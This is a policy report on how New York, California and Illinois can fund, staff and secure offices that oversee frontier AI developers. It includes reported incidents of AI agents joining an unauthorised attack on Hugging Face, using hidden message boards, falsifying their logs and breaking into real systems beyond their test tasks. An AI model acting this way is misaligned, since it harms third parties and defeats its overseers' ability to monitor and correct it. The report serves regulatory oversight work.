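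Two New York budgets give a rough idea of the cost per employee. The New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report* lists $1.7 million for ten new enforcement posts at the state's cannabis regulator, or $170,000 each. The fee also has to cover overheads, and DFS's whole proposed operating budget for 2025–26 was $471 million, or about $327,000 per employee. The table uses $170,000 as a low figure, $350,000 as a middle one and $1 million as a deliberately extravagant one.

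It assumes that either five or ten developers register and split the bill equally. The percentages are each developer's share of the bill relative to $500 million in annual revenue, and only companies with revenue above that amount owe the fee.

| Illustrative cost per post | Yearly cost of 20 posts | Each developer's share if five register | Each developer's share if ten register |
|---|---|---|---|
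| $170,000 | $3.4 million | $680,000 (0.14%) | $340,000 (0.07%) |
| $350,000 | $7 million | $1.4 million (0.28%) | $700,000 (0.14%) |
| $1 million | $20 million | $4 million (0.8%) | $2 million (0.4%) |

Even in the most expensive case, the smallest company that could owe the fee would pay less than one percent of its revenue. In the middle case with five developers, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay about 0.014%. If DFS divided a $7 million bill in proportion to revenue between two companies, one with revenue of $500 million and the other with $400 billion, the smaller would pay less than $9,000.

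So the developers can easily afford a serious technical office, and New York's law already makes them pay the cost of administering it. But in the middle case with five developers, each would pay more every year than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation. With so few payers, each has a good reason to challenge the department's accounts, especially if the developer thinks DIGIT is spending on work outside the act. DFS has some practice at this, because it already recovers costs from the insurers it supervises.

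The sums do not cover the computing power that testing requires. For comparison, Fox-Sowell reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. That is 14 times the illustrative office's middle-case budget.

### How well do states staff their other work on AI?

An agency without a fee like New York's depends on the state's general budget, and surveys suggest that states spend little on AI expertise. NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, reported in November 2026 that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of their AI initiatives. But according to Fox-Sowell's account of the survey, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge.

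Most of these officials govern the state's own use of AI, such as which chatbots its employees may use or how an agency buys software. Their shortages suggest how much help a regulator of AI companies could borrow, but don't show that the regulator itself will be short of staff. If Cal OES or IEMA-OHS needs an AI specialist in a hurry, the state's technology department is an obvious place to ask, but it may have nobody to spare.

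Privacy and security offices have similar trouble. According to NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026), 31 states now have a chief privacy officer or an equivalent, and many of these officials play a central part in governing AI, but most lack dedicated funding and enough staff. State security chiefs would be the natural people to call about an incident like the one at Hugging Face. In a survey by Deloitte for NASCIO (2026), 16% of them reported budget cuts, up from none in 2024, and the proportion reporting an increase of 6% or more fell from 40% to 22%. These officials had taken on AI work as their budgets tightened, with 94% helping to write their states' security policies for generative AI.

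For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and read 49 policy documents from 19 states. Council members described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had. North Carolina's rules for listing and reviewing the state's own AI systems were in effect, but the AI-specific procedures for challenging or correcting a decision were still only advisory. Nine interviews in one state are thin evidence about the country, and the study concerns government's own AI. Still, it shows a government setting up the paperwork before doing the harder work of acting on it, and an agency overseeing frontier developers could easily do the same.

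The federal government has had trouble too. Gaikwad and colleagues cite an earlier review that looked for public records of federal agencies carrying out 45 AI requirements and found them for fewer than 40%. Agencies may have carried out some of the rest without leaving a public record.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

A closer precedent is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, under which a government agency has to check private companies' use of AI. It was the first law in the country to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Employers that use such tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law alongside its many other duties.

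In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found problems with that enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Complaining was also difficult, since about three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

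The department's failure to look hard enough was a more basic problem than any lack of technical skill, because finding out whether an employer has posted a summary and a notice is level 1 work, which a clerk can do. More careful checks would still have had limits. According to research that Gaikwad and colleagues cite, the city's system established whether companies had followed the procedure and left it to other mechanisms to fix any bias. In August 2026 the comptroller also found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on governing its own use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

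DIGIT's clerical task is much easier than the city's. The city has a huge number of employers and no list of those that use hiring algorithms, while DIGIT will have a register that probably lists a handful of companies. One diligent employee could check all their websites every week. But incident reports are confidential, so nobody outside government could redo DIGIT's review of them the way the comptroller's auditors redid the city's review.

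## Can states hire specialists whom AI companies also want?

DIGIT plans to employ people who understand the technology. In August 2026 its parent department, the New York State Department of Financial Services, advertised for an assistant director to manage the office's "AI experts" and policy staff. *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) lists a salary of $127,507 to $160,911, plus $4,000 for anyone based in or near New York City. In September, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000, plus shares, to researchers who work on the safety of AI agents. The lowest salary in that range was more than double the most that DIGIT would pay the assistant director.

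No state can pay that much under its present pay rules. But a state office needs only a few specialists, and some people accept much lower pay to work for a government.

### How large is the gap?

Few state jobs involve testing AI models, so the closest comparisons are with jobs in security, data science and scientific inspection. In California, developers file SB 53 reports through a portal on the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that security staff will read them first. The *Civil Service Pay Scale* from CalHR, the state's human resources department, gives the pay range for the top grade of IT specialist.

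New York's comparable jobs are the Department of Financial Services' *Financial Services Specialist 2 (Cybersecurity), SG-23* (2026) and the Office of the Attorney General's *Data Scientist*, which supports investigations. Illinois's emergency agency, IEMA-OHS, already employs scientists to deal with radiation, including a *Radiological Field Services Section Manager (NUCLEAR SAFETY SCIENTIST II)* (2025). Illinois's best-paid comparable job is the Department of Innovation and Technology's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2025).

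The national institutes pay somewhat more. The pay range for CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The British range comes from the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*. The company ranges come from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job studying how to make models behave as intended; a similar Anthropic job paid in pounds; and OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026).

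| Employer | Job | Advertised yearly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (CalHR) | IT Specialist III | $114,084–$152,880 | July 2026 |
| New York State Department of Financial Services | Cybersecurity specialist | From $86,681 | June 2026 |
| New York State Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) | Assistant director for policy | $127,507–$160,911 | August 2026 |
| New York State Office of the Attorney General | Data scientist, investigations | $115,228 | Late 2025 |
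| IEMA-OHS | Nuclear safety scientist | $99,372–$146,676 | July 2025 |
| Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology | Chief AI officer | $160,000–$200,000 | December 2025 |
| CAISI (NIST) | Model evaluator | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research scientist | £85,000–£135,000 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher, paid in pounds | £250,000–£270,000, plus equity | January 2026 |
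| Anthropic | Alignment researcher, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000, plus equity | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Security researcher | $293,000–$405,000, plus equity and bonus | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000, plus equity | September 2026 |

The California and IEMA-OHS figures are monthly salaries multiplied by 12. The jobs differ, and someone who reviews filings need not be as accomplished as someone who invents new safety methods. But the lowest American company salary in the table is $93,000 above the highest state salary, not counting shares, which could be worth a great deal or very little.

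Company pay has also been rising quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for research into the dangers of AI that improves itself. By June, OpenAI had raised the range to $380,000 to $500,000. An earlier version of the San Francisco job at Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000. If a state spent a year getting a higher salary approved, company pay could have risen again by the time it advertised the job.

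### What holds state pay down?

States normally pay by grade. Everyone in a grade is paid within the same range, however scarce their skill, and a manager can't exceed the maximum to attract a candidate. In California, people new to state employment start at the minimum, according to *Strategic Technologies Leader*, a California Health and Human Services Agency advertisement for an IT Specialist III. An engineer with ten years' experience at OpenAI would therefore normally start in that job at $114,084.

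Even that figure is a little high. CalPERS, the state pension fund, tells applicants that California is cutting its employees' pay by 3% in exchange for five hours of leave a month. The cut runs through June 2027, according to a state advertisement for a *Business Analyst*.

Other rules shrink the pool of candidates. California requires its employees to live in the state, but this is a small burden because so many AI researchers already do. Immigration rules probably matter more. The New York department does not sponsor visas for the DIGIT jobs, and neither does the Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology for a technology post supporting the state's emergency agency. New York's attorney general can hire only US citizens as lawyers, according to the New York State Office of the Attorney General's *Assistant Attorneys General for the Bureau of Internet and Technology in NYC* (2025).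 Anthropic sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer to help. Because so many researchers in the field are foreign-born, this is a large advantage that closing the pay gap would not remove.

States can pay much more when they decide it is necessary. California pays an investment director between $284,004 and $425,004 a year, which is close to what OpenAI offers its security researcher. A senior actuary can earn about $201,500, and the medical director of a state hospital up to about $460,000. Private employers also want people with these skills, and the state has created separate pay grades for them.

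It could do the same for AI. The cost would be small, because reading incident reports competently takes at least one security engineer and one machine-learning researcher, but not a whole laboratory. Two salaries of $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's San Francisco range, would total $700,000 a year before benefits. Large developers pay for the RAISE Act's administration in New York, so five of them splitting that sum equally would each owe $140,000 a year.

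The harder problem may be paying specialists more than the officials they work for. CalHR's *Exempt Pay Scale* (2026) puts the top salary for the secretary of one California agency, which oversees several departments, at about $254,000. An engineer on $350,000 would earn far more than the secretary, and the agency would need to be ready to justify that to legislators. California has already set a precedent for such pay with its doctors and investment directors.

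### Do exempt posts and contracts help?

New York has put DIGIT's assistant directors in the "exempt class", so the department can choose them without a competitive examination. This should make it easier to hire an unusual candidate. Exempt status doesn't necessarily raise the salary, since the data scientist in the attorney general's office is also exempt and earns $115,228. The same office offers technology lawyers up to $178,463.

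Exempt employees also give up the job security that usually makes up for some of the low pay. They serve "at the pleasure of the appointing authority", so a governor's appointee could dismiss an engineer who had reached an awkward conclusion about a powerful company. The hiring is not especially quick either. Applications closed on September 17, and any appointment then needed approval from the governor's appointments office and the budget division. The law was due to take effect on January 1. The department listed the job of managing the AI experts as temporary.

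CAISI has had a faster way to hire. An official notice for its evaluator job used direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency skip much of the normal competition, because NIST had a "severe shortage of candidates" for such work. An agency must make a finding like this to use the authority, so the phrase doesn't show how severe the shortage was. Still, the job paid more than most of the state jobs, and NIST reported too few candidates.

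By the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of CAISI's teams as "not hiring at this time". (The center now adds an S to its name, for "super intelligence".) This may be lucky for the states, because some people who would have applied to CAISI could be willing to work for New York or California if a suitable job existed.

States can also use contracts to get around their pay grades. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) describes a manager who will oversee contractors as well as DIGIT's own operations staff. In Illinois, IEMA-OHS's *SCHOOL AND CAMPUS SAFETY (PSC)* (2026) offered a contractual worker $75 to $95 an hour. Over a year of 40-hour weeks, that is $156,000 to $197,600, well above the same agency's pay for a nuclear safety scientist.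 Illinois could presumably pay a security engineer at least as much as it offered for advice on school safety.

A contractor is most useful for a defined job, such as building a secure filing system or explaining a batch of logs. An agency that uses contractors for everything has nobody on staff to judge their work. California limits the confidential summaries about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and it's unclear whether a contractor would count as staff. The best-qualified contractors may also work for AI developers.

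### Fellowships and secondments

States could borrow some of the specialists they can't afford to hire from universities. NIST already has a similar arrangement, the Professional Research Experience Program, in which academic institutions provide researchers to work with the agency's own scientists. NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* advertised one such position at $60,000 to $120,000. CAISI's applied systems team also takes fellows through the National Academies, which run two application rounds a year. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers and partnerships with nonprofits.

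A state could make a similar arrangement with its public universities. A professor on secondment would keep a university salary and a job to go back to, and a recent graduate might accept modest pay for a year or two of unusual experience. The weakness is turnover, because a fellow who leaves after 18 months takes away knowledge of how each developer tests its models and which of its past reports proved incomplete. Fellows could write DIGIT's follow-up questions or study developers' test methods, but they are a poor choice as the only people on call when a 24-hour incident report arrives, especially if their start dates follow the academic calendar.

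### Newsom's four experts

Expert panels cost even less. On September 23, 2026, California's governor named four people to advise on carrying out an executive order about AI oversight. They will consider proposals that include placing independent reviewers inside AI companies and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

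The four are well qualified to advise on designing an institution. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on AI alignment and on new forms of regulation. Alondra Nelson was acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich of Stanford advised the federal AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and then the first White House chief digital officer. Judging by their official biographies, none of them mainly tests models or secures networks. The governor's office seems to have recognized this, because the group is also supposed to consult technical researchers.

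Only Goldman's biography mentions a job at a technology company, but the biographies are short and list positions, not consulting work, research grants or shareholdings. A state that relies on outside advisers should publish their financial interests along with their titles.

Panels are also slow. Newsom requested California's earlier report on frontier AI in September 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025. Nine months is reasonable for deciding what a law should require, but it is too long for an official who has just learned that a model has escaped its developer's control. The pool of available experts is also small. Hadfield, for instance, had reviewed a draft of that report.

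### Who accepts the lower pay, and for how long?

The United Kingdom provides the best evidence that a government can compete without matching company salaries. The top salary its AI Security Institute offered a research scientist was little more than half of Anthropic's minimum in pounds. The institute says it has still built one of the largest research teams in its field.

Part of the explanation is that Britain also made an exception on pay. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a security research job at £45,505 to £51,465. The AI Security Institute's minimum was 65% higher. Britain appears to pay enough that people who care about the work can afford to take it, even though they could earn far more elsewhere.

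The AI Security Institute's job advertisements also indicate what it thinks attracts specialists. One, *Misuse Red Team*, promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and the chance to work with frontier developers. Advertisements aren't evidence of why people joined, but a state would find it hard to match the influence and interesting technical work that this one describes.

State jobs do have one unusual attraction, which is access to confidential reports that the law compels AI companies to file. CAISI's partnerships with developers, by contrast, are voluntary. This access could strongly appeal to someone who wants to know what is going wrong inside AI companies. But a machine-learning researcher might still get bored if the job consists of reading documents, with no model to test. The researcher's skills would also go out of date within a year or two, and the better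 researchers will foresee this and leave or never apply. A state may need to offer some testing work to keep the people it needs for reading reports.

The terms of employment give some idea of how long public employers expect these specialists to stay, though figures on how long they actually stay would be more useful. New York's attorney general requires new lawyers to commit to two years, and the Turing job had a fixed two-year term. DIGIT's advertisement mentions a federal program that forgives student loans after 120 monthly payments, which rewards ten years of public service, but only for people with federal loans. A state would be wise to plan for specialists to leave after about two years, and to employ at least two whose terms don't end together.

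### Moving between regulator and industry

Most people who know how a frontier developer tests its models learned it by working for one. A former employee would know which records a company keeps and which parts of an incident report to question. DIGIT's deputy director for the RAISE Act came from an AI security company, though as a compliance expert.

Officials risk coming to see things as the companies do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technology laws tend to end up serving the largest companies, which have the most reason to influence them. A footnote cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's point that agencies short of expertise have to turn to experts from the industry they regulate. Dickinson concludes that legislators should rarely write special laws for new technologies and instead rely on general ones, such as those against fraud.

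That conclusion comes too late for three states, and Dickinson's argument relies on history and economic theory, not on the record of AI regulators, who have hardly started. The point about expertise is also a reason to hire engineers, because an agency without its own has to ask the developer what an incident means. Hiring a former OpenAI engineer creates a risk of bias, but leaving the job empty makes the agency dependent on OpenAI's current engineers, who have a much stronger reason to protect the company.

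Officials' plans for their next job can bias them too. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an engineer who leaves DIGIT for a better-paid job in the same field may well join a company whose reports the office reviews. An engineer hoping for such a job might go easy on the company or try to impress it with tough, expert questions.

A state could bar former officials from representing a developer before their old office, but a former DIGIT engineer could still go to work on OpenAI's models. A ban on joining any developer would protect the office better, but it would deter people who accept lower pay because they can return to industry later. It seems more sensible to require only that officials disclose job talks with a company as soon as the talks begin and stop handling its filings.

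States also need a rule about shares. A recruit from an AI company may own stock in it worth many years of state salary, and the stock could lose value if the state acts against the company. The recruit should either sell the stock or stay off that company's cases. In an office with two specialists, having only one available for every OpenAI report would be a serious problem.

### Can AI tools make up for a small staff?

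AI can already do some of the reading, as it did in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but the three investigators were specialists who could tell when the AI gave a bad answer.

State enforcers are starting to build their own AI tools. The New York State Office of the Attorney General has advertised for a manager to take AI tools "from concept through deployment" in its work. Its job listing *Director, Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, NYS AG (6454)* (2026) offered $142,032 to $149,287 for a more senior post. The same tools could compare two versions of a safety framework or search a company's logs for events missing from its report, though neither job is specifically about frontier developers.

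AI would save the most staff time on clerical work, where an official can quickly check its answer against the document. It would save less time on judging incidents, because an official can't easily tell when it has overlooked the crucial message. An agency could measure how often a tool misses problems by hiding known ones in sample files and counting how many it finds. AI therefore makes a good engineer more productive but can't safely replace one, which is another reason to pay two specialists well instead of hiring many people who can't check the results.

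The most capable AI tools come from the companies that the states oversee. If DIGIT used an OpenAI model to review OpenAI's incident report, the review might favor the company, even if no one intended it. The model might also have the same blind spots as the one that caused the incident. Officials could test for favoritism by swapping the companies' names in otherwise identical documents. They could also run a competitor's model on the same files, though two models can make the same mistake.

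Sending OpenAI's confidential report to a competitor's model could expose OpenAI's secrets to a rival. Using OpenAI's own model would avoid that, but the questions could reveal to OpenAI what investigators suspect. An agency would need a contract that stops the provider from seeing or keeping its queries, or it could run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers. Running its own model gives the state more control, but requires staff who can set the model up, secure it and tell whether it is good enough for the job.

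## What access to models can a state obtain, and can it keep that access secure?

A state engineer can examine only the models and records that the state can get. Anyone can pay to use a company's commercial models, so an agency could start testing those immediately. But the most dangerous models may not be on sale. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. One such internal model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. No state agency has an explicit right to test these models.

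### Kinds of access

With black-box access, a tester can only send a model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity, meaning the calculations that lead to each answer. Some kinds of access fall in between, revealing more than a customer sees without handing over the model itself:

| Access | What a tester can find out | What could leak |
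|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Very little, apart from the tests themselves |
| Version with safeguards removed | What the model can do when no filter blocks it | A login that lets a thief use the model for hacking or weapons work |
| Written reasoning and logs | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it suspected a test | Trade secrets, victims' data, and text that a rival could use to train its own model |
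| Fine-tuning (further training by the tester) | Whether extra training brings out abilities the model had not shown | A version that someone has trained to do harm |
| Weights and internal activity | Signs of deception that don't appear in the model's written answers | The whole model, which a thief could run with no safeguards at all |
| Unreleased models used inside the company | Dangers that exist before the public has heard of the model | Product plans and research methods |

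A company might give a tester only black-box access to an unreleased model, so the last row can combine with any of the others.

Safeguards can hinder even people who only want to read logs. The outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the agents' transcripts, and its cybersecurity filters caused problems at first. OpenAI let them use the model without those filters, which METR called "crucial for our work".

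METR also found from the written reasoning that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the group cheat. An officer with only a list of commands and server addresses would have known what the agents did, but not that they considered it unethical. Written reasoning is also some of the best evidence of whether a model meant to deceive its developer.

Companies sometimes give outsiders this much access voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit work with their most capable internal models and see those models' raw reasoning.

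A state could do a good deal without fine-tuning or white-box access. These matter mainly when a tester suspects that a model is hiding what it can do, and few state offices are likely to have anyone who could use them well.

### What can the agencies demand?

California and Illinois give their agencies documents but no stated power to demand access to a model. New York's DIGIT probably can't demand access by rule either, but it might be able to require unredacted safety frameworks. A developer could argue that its right to redact the published version also covers the state's copy.

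Any agency could open a commercial account, but the company might suspend the account if it saw the customer trying to extract weapons instructions. Bommasani and colleagues suggested safe harbors that would protect third-party evaluators from legal trouble when they test models. SB 53 has no such safe harbor.

A state's closest access to an unreleased model is a confidential summary of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use. The developer writes the summary and decides how much detail to include. None of the acts gives the agency a stated right to see the assessments themselves.

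In Illinois, a private auditor will see more than the state does. From 2028, an auditor hired by a large developer must have access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The state will get only a redacted audit report, and the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. But the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An attorney general who opened an investigation during that time could try to subpoena it.

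Public-records law should not worry developers much. California exempts incident reports, summaries about internal use and whistleblowers' reports from disclosure, and the general records laws of New York and Illinois let agencies withhold trade secrets. But Cal OES and California's attorney general may send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but someone could still steal a copy from any office that receives one.

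A lawsuit may give a state more access to a model than any of the reporting rules. California's rules of civil procedure let each side inspect and test the other's electronic information, so the state's lawyers could ask for technical access in their case against OpenAI. Litigation is slow, however, and OpenAI would probably resist the request. A judge might also limit it or require the state's experts to keep what they saw secret.

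### What Anthropic's public report left out

Recent reviews of Anthropic show that a right to read unredacted documents would be valuable even without access to a model. In August 2026 the company published a Risk Report that assessed the chance of its models causing a catastrophe. It gave METR a fuller internal version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on that internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They considered whether Anthropic's models might pursue unintended aims. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.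 A reader of the public report could therefore have agreed with its main conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much.

A second review, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It drew on the private report and a great deal of other confidential data. The public report had said that the research was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's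 early-warning threshold.

The public wording was not false, so a state lawyer checking it for misstatements would probably have found nothing to pursue. But a regulator would want to know that the company was so close to a threshold. Cal OES and DIGIT receive summaries, which a company could write as cautiously as the public report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR's better access did not make that evidence public. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

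A state official could read the full text of a developer's report and tell the public whether the redactions were fair, as METR has done for Anthropic. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and judged the redactions against four criteria. An agency could do this work without a laboratory, but it would need a legal right to the documents and a couple of people able to understand them.

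Companies sometimes find problems because they have to prepare records for an outsider. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A state that regularly asked for records might prompt companies to recheck them in the same way.

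All this evidence comes from a company that chose to give outsiders access. A developer with more to hide might have refused, so the gap between its public and private reports could be larger.

### What could the Hugging Face investigators see?

After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research worked under tighter limits, and METR published the terms. On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. This period excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the continued break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

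The investigation also excluded some of the questions most useful to a regulator: whether the attack fitted a wider pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI.

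The first visit was planned to last only two days. The investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit they had another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

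The extra time and data changed the investigators' understanding of the attack. At first they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that assigned work to many of the others. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the published account would not have included this.

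The investigators also tested whether the records were complete. They chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A state engineer could run the same check on any developer's logs, and it would be a good way to catch a company that handed over a selective set.

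The investigators could not rerun the main model to see what it would do in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. These were sensible security measures, but a state that wanted to be able to rerun a model after an incident would need a rule requiring developers to keep a sealed copy and make it available for supervised tests.

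OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private report had more than 100. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the model. METR took no payment but estimated that it used $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's model during the six days.

Because the access was voluntary, a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. METR admitted that it was conscious of this risk and that it affected its judgment calls on drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A state inspector with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about offending the company, which is perhaps the best argument for such a right.

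By October, Anthropic was offering better terms. It gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can still require some redactions, and because it granted this access voluntarily, it can presumably withdraw it.

### What would a state need to handle models safely?

A tester risks causing an accident as well as suffering a theft. During a cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's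 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

The institute is one of the most experienced testers in the world, so a new state laboratory should expect to make mistakes too. A model that a laboratory means to keep offline can still be connected to the internet by mistake. The four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. A state would need isolated machines, and someone who did not set up the test should check that the machines are isolated.

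Logging is just as important, to reconstruct an accident and to see which employees opened which files. The logs should be kept on a separate system that the model can't reach, since the ExploitGym agents falsified parts of their own records.

Access keys need protection too. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to reach public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Someone who stole a key to a model without safeguards could do far more damage by using the model for hacking until someone noticed. A developer can reduce this risk by issuing keys that work only from particular machines and expire after each test.

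A small office could copy METR's rules for handling confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This limits what a dishonest employee can steal. California already has a link to METR, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Task Force.

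SB 53 requires Cal OES to protect the summaries it receives about developers' internal use of their models, but does not specify background checks, isolated computers or a security standard. Staff should have to pass a background check before they read such material.

Testing is harder for a state when it involves classified material. A tester may need to know which details are secret to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, and a state cannot clear its own employees to see those details. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors security clearances for some state officials, but access to weapons design information generally requires separate federal approval. Emergency and homeland security agencies such as Cal OES and IEMA-OHS are more likely than a financial regulator to have cleared staff already. Even so, states would do better to leave nuclear testing to federal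 experts and ask for a summary of the results.

### How good is the states' own security?

Two of the offices that will enforce these laws have had serious security failures. In April 2021, a ransomware attack compromised the network of the Illinois attorney general's office, which will receive incident reports under SB 315. In 2022, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, launched an online firearms dashboard that accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry permits.

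Neither case involved AI companies' secrets, and both offices have had years to improve. Still, the California leak is a useful warning because it happened without a hack. An office with good security software can still expose its data if the staff who publish that data don't understand what they are releasing. An incident report could describe a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed yet, so a careless release could help someone repeat the attack.

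### Would inspections make theft more likely?

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Model weights are the most valuable target for theft. Once someone has copied them, the developer can't stop that person from running the model.

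A state can inspect a model without holding a copy. Its engineers could work on the developer's premises or remotely run tests, including white-box tests, on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Because the state would not have the weights, the risk of theft from a government computer is only a weak argument against inspection, though it is a strong argument against sending weights to Albany or Sacramento.

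Inspectors who examine a model at the developer's site might still reveal secrets in conversation or take them to a later job at a competitor. Developers already face some of this risk because current laws require them to send confidential reports to state offices. The agencies therefore need secure storage and careful staff even if they never inspect a model.

The main drawback of working on site is that the developer controls the equipment. It can watch what the inspectors ask, slow down their tests or give them a different version of the model. When METR worked at OpenAI, for example, the company decided how many tokens (small pieces of text) METR could process a minute. The limit was 40 million at first, and OpenAI had raised it to 400 million by the last visit, which made the analysis much faster.

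Inspectors can guard against some of this. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer calculated a hash of the weights in front of an inspector, a later inspector could repeat the calculation to confirm that the model was the same one. Inspectors would also have to check the records of the systems running the model to confirm that it is the one the company uses. They should be able to take copies of the logs that support their findings, so that the evidence survives if the company deletes its own. They should first remove from the copies any personal data and trade secrets that the state doesn't need.

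## How much computing power does independent testing need, and do states have it?

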